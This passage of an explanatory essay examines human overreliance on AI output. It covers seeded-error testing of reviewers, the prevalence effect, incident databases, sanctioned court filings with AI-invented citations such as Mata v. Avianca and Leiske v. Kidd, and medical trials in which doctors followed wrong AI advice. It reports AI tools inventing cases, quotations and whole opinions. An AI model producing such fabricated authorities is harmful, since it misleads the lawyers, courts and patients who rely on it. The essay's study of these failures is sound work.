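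A firm should plant omissions as well as false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of each kind of error in AI-drafted patient messages. Even a varied set of planted errors may not match the errors the AI really makes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in research papers, acknowledges that the planted errors may be unlike real ones and that nobody knows how common each type is in practice.

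It suggests estimating the real mix of errors by scaling up the number of genuine errors that reviewers find. If reviewers catch 25% of the planted errors of some type and report five genuine ones, there were probably about 20 genuine errors, of which 15 got through. The estimate is reliable only if the genuine errors were as easy to find as the planted ones.

Staff should know that the firm plants errors, roughly how often, and how it will use the results, but they needn't know which outputs contain the errors. Before the test starts, the firm should agree these terms with staff or their representatives and get legal advice on employment and privacy. Secret testing might show more natural behaviour for a while, but once staff discovered it, they would have reason to distrust both the tests and the employer.

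**Safe removal.** A false account number in a payment form can move real money, unlike the false image of a gun on an airport screen. Before the test starts, the firm needs a register of every seeded error and a block that stops the resulting action whatever the reviewer decides. It could use one of its own account numbers and have the payment system refuse any transfer to it. As soon as Maria decides, the system should reveal the error and restore the correct form. Someone also has to look for copies, because she may already have forwarded the form or pasted its contents elsewhere. If the firm can't guarantee that the block will work, it should run the test in a copy of the system.

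A reviewer who misses nothing in a short test may still have a high miss rate. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *m* is roughly 3/*n*, so *n* trials without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 10% after 30 trials, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. The same arithmetic applies to auditing the AI itself. Lijo calculates that the firm in his example would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors before it could stop checking.

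Results that include misses are uncertain too. Twelve misses in 40 trials is a rate of 30%, but the true rate could be from about 17% to 47%. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 30% to 20%, the firm would need about 290 seeded errors before the change and another 290 after. Three hundred trials also give less information about the whole workforce if they come from three people instead of a hundred, because each person has their own habits.

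Timing can also distort the results. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. The smaller figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, a firm that tests its reviewers the week after a well-publicised mistake will probably underestimate how often they normally accept wrong outputs.

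### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Adding 40 wrong answers to Maria's 200 would raise the share that are wrong from 2% to about 18%. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology. Maria would therefore probably catch a larger share of errors in the test than in her normal work.

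In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined how the share of cancerous cells in a set of white blood cell images affects labeling errors. Students sorted the images in blocks and knew what share of each block was cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As the share rose, misses became less common and false alarms more common. Epping and colleagues attribute this to a systematic bias in how people evaluate and respond to what they see. When almost all the images are normal, people tend to label doubtful ones as normal too.

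Because the bias pushes everyone the same way, adding people doesn't necessarily correct it. At 10%, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a typical student did alone. Requiring a further check whenever any one person has a doubt would miss fewer, but it would also raise more false alarms.

A better AI model can therefore leave its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. If an upgrade cuts the error rate from 10% to 2% but reviewers' acceptance of wrong outputs rises from 30% to 60%, the share of outputs that are wrong and accepted falls from 3% to 1.2%. The upgrade is still worthwhile, but accepted errors fall by a factor of 2.5, while total errors fall by a factor of five. Errors that an attacker plants may not become rarer at all, and reviewers would now accept twice as many of them.

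These acceptance rates are invented, and sorting cells differs from checking a payment form. The students judged each image in isolation, while Maria can look up a supplier's record. The prevalence effect also differs from the reduced checking in Lijo's model, where people deliberately spend less time because errors have become rare. Both could happen at once, and an acceptance rate can't separate them, but recording how long people spend on each item would help.

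Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. The platform mixes images with known answers into the work and gives people feedback on those images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the ordinary images throughout. When the researchers increased the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images but raised more false alarms.

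Seeded errors with feedback may thus improve the performance they are supposed to measure. That is welcome, but the measured rate may not last once the tests stop. To estimate how staff perform on ordinary days, the firm should seed errors sparingly and spread them over many people and months. Maria might see two or three a year, which is far too few to judge her by but still useful for estimating the whole department's rate.

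### What incident counts can show

Counting publicly reported failures takes much less work than planting errors. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 entries from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Three language models read each entry's title and description, and an entry counted as overreliance only if all three agreed. By that standard, 147 entries (11%) were overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the number of such incidents has grown as AI use has spread, and that they have remained a sustained share of all reported incidents.

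To check the labels, one of the researchers read 100 entries without seeing the models' verdicts and agreed with them on 78. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.53. According to the paper, half of these entries came from the labelled group, but its validation results show only 37 with a positive label, so it is unclear exactly how the sample was drawn.

Taken at face value, the results imply that the researcher found overreliance in 26 of the 37 labelled entries and in 11 of the 63 others. If the same shares held across the database, about 310 entries would involve overreliance, more than twice the published count. This is a very rough estimate based on one person's reading. But it shows that a strict labelling rule can miss more cases than it wrongly includes when most entries are unlabelled. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels only to describe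 trends and want more validation before anyone makes stronger claims.

Even if every incident were labeled perfectly, the data would still lack the number of times people used AI. If reported incidents doubled while use grew tenfold, the rate per use would fall by 80%. The number of reported incidents also depends on how many journalists look for them and how many people submit reports. Expressing overreliance as a share of all incidents doesn't solve the problem, because an increase in deepfake reports could shrink that share even if no one became more careful.

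Someone must also notice the harm, trace it to an AI output and make it public before a database can include the incident. When lawyers cite invented cases, opponents and judges look them up. A firm that shreds its contracts too early because of a wrong AI output may never learn why it lost a dispute, and would have little reason to publicise the mistake if it did. A database will therefore overrepresent the kinds of failure that other people check for.

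Incident reports are still useful for finding routes to harm that belong in a threat model, since one well-documented case proves that a route exists. The missing denominator is easier to find inside the firm, where the assistant's logs show how many retention questions and payment forms Maria's department handled. The firm can then report known errors per thousand of each. It should put the seeded-error results beside those rates, because a department that catches few errors will also have few known errors.

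## Invented legal authorities and the checks that failed

When a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, the judge's ruling often serves as an incident report. The judge usually explains who wrote the text, who signed it, who was supposed to check it and who found the error. Employers rarely examine their own mistakes in such detail, and they publish the results even less often.

### Mata v. Avianca

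The best-known of these cases is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. When the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply. The reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about fabricated AI output.

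Searching a database of court decisions for any of the six names should have exposed the problem. The lawyers said their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. That may explain why they turned to ChatGPT, but it also made ChatGPT's answers harder for them to check than for most lawyers.

After the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had invented those too when asked for the cases, and they contained more false citations. The check relied on ChatGPT's own output instead of an outside source, and a system that can make up a case's name can also make up its text. Several pages of judicial prose probably looked more convincing than the citation had.

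In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fabricated opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after others had challenged them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" "Existing law" refers to the rule that a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that existing law supports its arguments, or that there are serious grounds for changing the law.

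### Leiske v. Kidd

Lack of preparation can't explain the errors in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 dispute over the advance payment of legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Richard Rollo, who signed the plaintiffs' brief, chaired the AI subcommittee of his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that since July 2025 the firm had required an experienced lawyer to check AI output for errors and omissions, and that over 200 employees had taken its AI ethics training by the time it filed the brief.

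Rollo was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to help draft and condense the arguments, and assigned a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations. He filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) described what happened next in an order of 1 July in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. Rollo's side filed the brief on 22 January. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, Rollo's side admitted that it had used generative AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations, blamed an oversight in the paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief.

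The correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but kept the false descriptions of the cases. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that the financial interests of people who manage a company usually align with the company's own. The real decision concerns someone's use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea.

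Removing the quotation marks made the errors harder to find, because each kind of error needs a different check.

| Error in the brief | Look up the case name | Search the opinion for the quoted words | Read the relevant part of the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Misses it | Catches it | Usually catches it |
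| False description of a real case, without quotation marks | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the reader understands the case |

A paralegal can look up a case name in seconds, but reading the opinion closely enough to see that it doesn't support an argument may take half an hour and some legal judgement. If a firm tells staff to "check the citations" without saying which check it means, they will probably do the quicker one. Will's order refers to citations that did not exist, while Brinsa describes the cited cases as real. If most of them were real, looking up their names would have given false reassurance.

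The defendants' lawyers wrote again to list the remaining errors and point out similar problems in other briefs from the same side. Rollo's side replied on 29 January that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". It also complained that the defendants had gone to the court without discussing the errors first. Will rejected the complaint because there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations.

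Rollo's clients won the underlying dispute on 2 February. A firm that judged its AI use by court results would have counted the brief as a success.

The July order didn't establish why the original citation check had failed. Will asked Rollo what instructions the paralegal had received, what tools the staff had used, whether any lawyer had verified the cited text, and whether the paralegal's edits had reached the final version. Each question concerns a different possible weakness. For instance, if the paralegal found the errors but nobody copied the edits into the final brief, more careful reading would not have helped. A firm could ask the same questions about its own checks before anything goes wrong.

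Inattention is a weaker explanation for the failed correction, because the opponents had already pointed out what was wrong. Rollo might have reread the opinions and still believed the AI's account of them, which would be strong automation bias, or he might have been in a hurry and never opened them. Will asked him about this too. Other lawyers have failed at the same step. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes a case from June 2026 in which lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that had more of them.

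In November Will ordered Rollo to pay the court $2,500. According to a news report quoted in the Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), she found a "lack of care" in his failure to verify the brief. Brinsa writes that he had accepted full responsibility by then. Will saw no point in sending him to an AI ethics course because he had already taken several and led the firm's internal training.

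The court's rules normally hold a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. Will decided that the firm's policy and training qualified, and spared the firm. That may be fair, but it gives firms a reason to write policies and record attendance at training whether or not either one reduces errors. The brief shows that an organisation can have a sound policy, a trained workforce and two people assigned to the check, and still send out false statements. The training may still have helped, since some of the 200 people who took it may have caught errors that never reached a court.

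### Sullivan & Cromwell and the checks nobody made

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Legal Cheek (2026) reports that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. According to Above the Law (2026), Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich learned of the errors on Thursday 16 April and sent the court a letter of apology two days later.

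In its letter, the firm told the court that it had comprehensive policies and training requirements for AI, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Richards Layton had them too, and in both cases opponents found the errors. The firms' corrections differed more. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) describes a schedule of errors attached to the letter. Sullivan & Cromwell had also reviewed all its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI. Such a review is a better response to any accepted wrong output, because the working habits that let one error through have probably let others through.

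Part of the motion asked for *ex parte* relief, which a court can grant before it hears from the other side. If the judge had relied on the motion and granted the request at once, the opponents might have found the errors only after the order took effect. Opponents are excellent reviewers because they can look up the real cases and have a strong motive to find mistakes, but the firm can't control when they review its work.

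Some lawyers rely on citation checks that their AI tools don't perform. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a case where outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent authorities had appeared in eight filings. The lawyer who used the AI tool said she had believed, wrongly, that it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal research service, and that it checked citations itself. Her firm could have discovered the mistake in a few minutes by giving the tool a made-up citation and seeing whether it flagged it.

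A signature also doesn't prove that the signer checked the document. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case in which three lawyers were responsible for a brief containing authorities that AI had invented. One was the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. Local counsel's approval was much like that of Maria's manager, who only skimmed the page.

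A lawyer may not realise there is AI output to check. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search, according to an extract posted by guestposter (2026) in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*. A policy on chatbots could easily fail to cover an AI answer that appears above ordinary search results.

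### Error rates of legal research tools

Using a specialised legal tool instead of a general chatbot does not eliminate hallucinations. Many of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and then composes an answer from them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that such systems hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

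Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* lists the products in the study as Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI and OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model. The researchers tested companies' claims that their legal tools avoided or eliminated hallucinations, and the results contradicted those claims. The inclusion of GPT-4 shows how old the test is. The figures describe what lawyers were buying at the time, and a firm should not use them to estimate the error rate of a current product.

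Even a much lower rate can matter when a lawyer combines many answers. If a memo uses ten answers and each has an independent 17% chance of containing an error, there is an 84% chance that at least one is wrong. At 1% per answer, the chance is still almost 10%. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Retrieval should make invented cases rarer because the system starts from real documents, but the system can still misdescribe them. A reader who clicks the link will then find a genuine decision and have to read it to discover the error.

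### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began compiling a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in April 2025. It includes cases in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and some in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

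It therefore misses errors nobody noticed, errors opponents pointed out but the court never addressed, and filings a lawyer withdrew before a ruling. It also covers some countries better than others. Charlotin told Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, that he covers the United States especially well because its court records are easier to get. A separate UK tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026, according to Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

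Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November.

But a running total can only go up, and the number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, and at that pace it would end with about 200.

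Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The total rose by about 1,620 between late December and late November, but the four quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. The other 230 or so are probably mostly older decisions that he added later. Recent quarters have had less time for such additions, so their counts are likely to rise more than those of earlier quarters. This lag may explain much of the smaller drop between the first two quarters, but the drop from 376 to about 200 seems too large for it to explain fully.

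Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He also thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. Given how many documents people file, that is reasonable if he means cases that courts caught. But someone has to open the cited opinion to spot a false description of a real case, so a count of court decisions probably understates such errors more than it understates invented cases. If AI tools now invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, the count will fall faster than the number of errors.

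Trackers can also overcount. On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Smith* on a criminal appeal brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked them sufficiently but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not decide where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, listed the case as an AI incident anyway. The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't involved, so the tracker should have listed AI involvement as unknown.

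### Who files these papers

Pfefferkorn used Charlotin's data to examine 114 US cases, from June 2023 to early October 2025, in which courts or opponents suspected or showed that a lawyer's filing contained AI errors. Of the 129 firms and public bodies involved, half were lawyers working alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than a thousand lawyers. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Thirty-four cases named the AI tool. Some version of ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw tools in six, and LexisNexis tools in three.

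Small firms' share of the errors doesn't establish that they are more careless, because the data don't include how many briefs firms of each size filed or how many of those briefs used AI. If small firms file most of the briefs in the courts where these cases arise, they will account for most of the errors even if they are just as careful as large firms. The data also lack the usage figures needed to compare ChatGPT with Westlaw.

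Small firms may still be at greater risk. Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads and too little support. A lawyer who works alone may also have no colleague to read a brief before it is filed, so opposing counsel may be the first to check it. Large firms usually have more people who can review a brief, although *Leiske* shows that assigning people to a check doesn't guarantee that it works.

Most people who file court papers citing invented authorities aren't lawyers. Pfefferkorn left out 160 US cases involving people who represented themselves, more than all the lawyers' cases combined. These people often can't afford a lawyer and may depend on free or cheap AI tools. They also have less training in judging whether a real decision supports the argument, which is the harder part of the check. Professional bodies can't discipline them, and training for lawyers probably wouldn't reach them.

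### What courts have done

Penalties vary widely. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 towards the opponents' fees for time spent dealing with fabrications. The court also referred the lawyer to the state bar and recommended a finding of incompetence to practise. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reports that a disciplinary tribunal in England struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations in his own defence.

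UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority declined to sanction the lawyer. A dissenting judge argued for a sanction like those the court had imposed in other recent AI cases.

A lawyer's conduct after the errors are discovered often affects the penalty. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline, while candour, delay, concealment and blame-shifting often determine how severe the consequences become. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had disclosed his errors quickly and taken full responsibility. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake but didn't mention that the errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly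 and intentionally violated his duty of candour.

Leniency for a prompt apology gives lawyers a good reason to admit an error, which limits the damage once someone has found it. It does less to make them check beforehand, and a lawyer who expects leniency might even check less.

Courts have also changed what people must certify when they file a document. An *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order* by Leah Case, chief judge of one of Florida's judicial circuits, required anyone who used generative AI to disclose it on the face of the document and certify that they had verified the content. Such a rule works only if people know they have used AI. Someone who took a citation from a search engine's AI answer might not realize they had anything to disclose.

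In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida replaced the varied local orders with a single rule. Its *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) makes everyone who signs a filing represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Possible sanctions include reprimand, contempt, costs and dismissal of the proceedings, according to the Appellate Practice Section of The Florida Bar. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a rule specific to AI, which requires lawyers and people representing themselves to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. Those who disobey could lose their case.

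Florida's approach has the advantage that nobody needs to establish where an error came from, so it would cover a case like Nebraska's, where the court never found out. It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers a correct citation attached to a false description, as in the corrected *Leiske* brief. Will could rely on the broader duty to present arguments that existing law supports.

A lawyer can sign either kind of certification without opening the cited opinions. The lawyers in *Mata* and *Leiske* had already certified their filings by signing them. A court could instead require lawyers to link each citation to the decision in an official database, which would make invented cases hard to file. Requiring copies would be weaker, since the lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies that ChatGPT had invented.

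For now, courts depend heavily on opponents to find the errors, and the opponents bear the cost unless the judge orders someone to reimburse them. This works best when both sides have capable lawyers. If the other side has no lawyer, or never responds, a judge or clerk may be the only person who can catch the errors.

### Do sanctions deter?

Known cases rose sharply after the widely publicized *Mata* sanctions. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found strong growth from May 2023 to mid-December 2025. This doesn't show that the sanctions failed, because lawyers' use of AI was also growing and there might have been even more cases without the sanctions. The same analysis suggests that courts kept sanctions moderate partly because incidents were becoming so common.

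The fall in cases in 2026 is no better evidence that sanctions work. It came after courts had imposed some much heavier penalties, but AI models were improving over the same period. AI use has probably continued to grow. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If that pattern holds more widely, detected errors per use have fallen faster than the number of cases. But summer associates' use of AI is a poor guide to its use by people who represent themselves, and the survey doesn't separate the effect of better tools from the effect of fear of sanctions.

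A rough calculation suggests that small fines alone should have little effect. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and a lawyer who bills $300 an hour needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all costs $1,000. If one unchecked brief in twenty contains a fabrication and someone notices half of those, a $5,000 fine has an expected cost of $125 per brief. An order to pay $55,000 would raise that to $1,375, more than checking costs. These figures are invented and leave out the embarrassment, lost clients and risk to a lawyer's licence that probably worry lawyers more than the fine.

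A penalty also can't deter people who don't realise they are taking a risk. Pfefferkorn found that in many of the cases she studied, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools may produce inaccurate results. News of sanctions could inform those lawyers of the risk, even if the size of the fine made no difference. It would be less useful to someone like Rollo, who taught the subject.

Researchers could test whether Florida's new rule works by drawing random samples of filings from Florida and from similar states without such a rule, before and after May 2026, and running every citation through an automatic checker. They could then compare how the number of nonexistent cases per thousand citations changed in Florida and in the other states. People filing in all of these states would have access to the same improving AI models, so a larger fall in Florida would be some evidence that the rule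 worked. The samples would also include errors that no opponent or judge had noticed. Lawyers would need to read a smaller sample by hand to measure false descriptions of real cases.

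## Wrong medical advice and the clinicians who follow it

Medical researchers can measure how much a wrong AI answer changes a professional's decision by giving doctors cases with known diagnoses and planting errors in the advice. Court rulings can't provide that measurement, though they do explain why particular errors weren't caught.

### The trial by Qazi and colleagues

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. Half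 of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, and the difference grew to 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Doctors with the flawed set put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

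Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it. If they would have scored 75% alone, the good advice raised their score by about ten points and the flawed set lowered it by less than two. If they would have scored 85% alone, the good advice added nothing and the flawed set caused the whole difference between the groups. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a tool would want to know which is closer to the truth.

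The average also understates the effect of wrong advice because it includes three cases in which both groups were offered sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap on the other three was about 23 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the gap was probably wider among doctors who read a wrong recommendation.

The trial is weak evidence about the effect of training because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group. The 20 hours of training may have helped a good deal without removing the problem.

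Bad AI advice can leave clinicians worse off than no advice. In an older study reported by McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly on their own. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, about four times the gain from the standard model.

### Whether wrong advice from AI is special

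In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu wrote that the effect it found resembles that of any wrong information, including a colleague's mistaken opinion. They think how a doctor should respond to AI advice depends on whether the doctor or the AI is more accurate and whether they tend to make the same errors.

Suppose that in 100 cases a doctor alone would be right 75 times and an AI 90 times. A doctor who always followed the AI would improve from 75 to 90, however the errors were distributed. But the overlap between their errors determines how much the doctor could gain by questioning the AI. If the doctor would have made the same mistake in eight of the ten cases the AI gets wrong, the two disagree 19 times, and the doctor is right in only two of those. If none of their errors coincide, they disagree 35 times and the doctor is right in ten. Careful work on the disagreements could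 then correct all ten of the AI's errors instead of two.

Errors that researchers plant may overlap less with doctors' own errors than an AI's natural mistakes do. The trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) suggests how large the natural overlap can be. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with help from an AI model, which displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of them. Their final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction 93 times, but only 12 diagnoses met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The pathologists probably also got most of the 93 wrong without the AI, so the matches overstate how often they deferred to it. Meanwhile, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right.

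The balance was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their answer to agree with it 67 times, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 divided by all 560 assessments. Because that total includes assessments where the AI was right, the rate doesn't measure how often the experts accepted wrong advice.

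Doctors can also underuse a system that is more accurate than they are. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases. Doctors with conventional resources had a median score of 74%, and those who also had GPT-4 scored 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors failed to benefit, but they may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

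To test whether AI advice is especially misleading, researchers could give doctors the same wrong advice but vary its apparent source. They would randomly assign doctors to see the advice labelled as an AI's, see it labelled as a colleague's, or get no advice. They would describe both sources as having the same track record, since it is reasonable to follow a more accurate source more often. If doctors followed the advice more often when it was labelled as an AI's, that would suggest the label made it more misleading. If they followed it equally often under both labels, the result would support Zwaan and her co-authors. The group without advice would show how many doctors make the same mistake anyway.

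In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but half the participants saw it labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made both groups of doctors much less accurate, and the label made no detectable difference. The radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality but relied on it just as much.

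These results favour the reply, but they don't rule out a moderate difference. Researchers would need nearly 400 decisions under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often doctors follow wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues had about 265. They also had no group without advice.

The paper describes 28% of the radiologists as "susceptible" because they gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, while another 28% resisted it both times. If every radiologist had an even chance of being misled on each X-ray, about a quarter would fall into each group by chance. A hospital that used such a short test to decide which doctors were safe with AI would mostly be sorting them at random.

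Even if doctors treat an AI and a colleague alike, the two differ in other ways. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and can then discuss it. An AI assistant may offer its opinion on every patient before the doctor has looked at the case. A fault in a widely used model can also reach many hospitals at once, while a colleague's mistaken belief affects the people who ask.

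### Experience and missed cancers

Radiologists grade mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps determine the patient's next step. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

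| Experience | Readers | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but there were only five of them, so their exact error rate is uncertain. As in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, nobody read the images without suggestions, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping readers. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often patients would be harmed, but because of the prevalence effect, readers might well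 be more likely to follow a wrong suggestion if such suggestions were rarer.

Experience protected readers more fully in two other studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% with or without AI.

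In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of breast lesions with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early trainees chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate agreed with expert opinion and 45.3% when it didn't. Trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation did about equally well in both situations (90.7% and 89.3%). The wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so someone who knew the subject could probably tell they were absurd.

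Experience may help less when the AI fails to flag something. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases alone, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also looked at these images slightly less intently, making fewer fixations per second.

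When the tool wrongly flagged healthy tissue, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% when they read alone. The tool displays a suspicion score with each flag, and low scores may have reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled the patient. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces an example in which the false flags had scores of only 10% and 35%.

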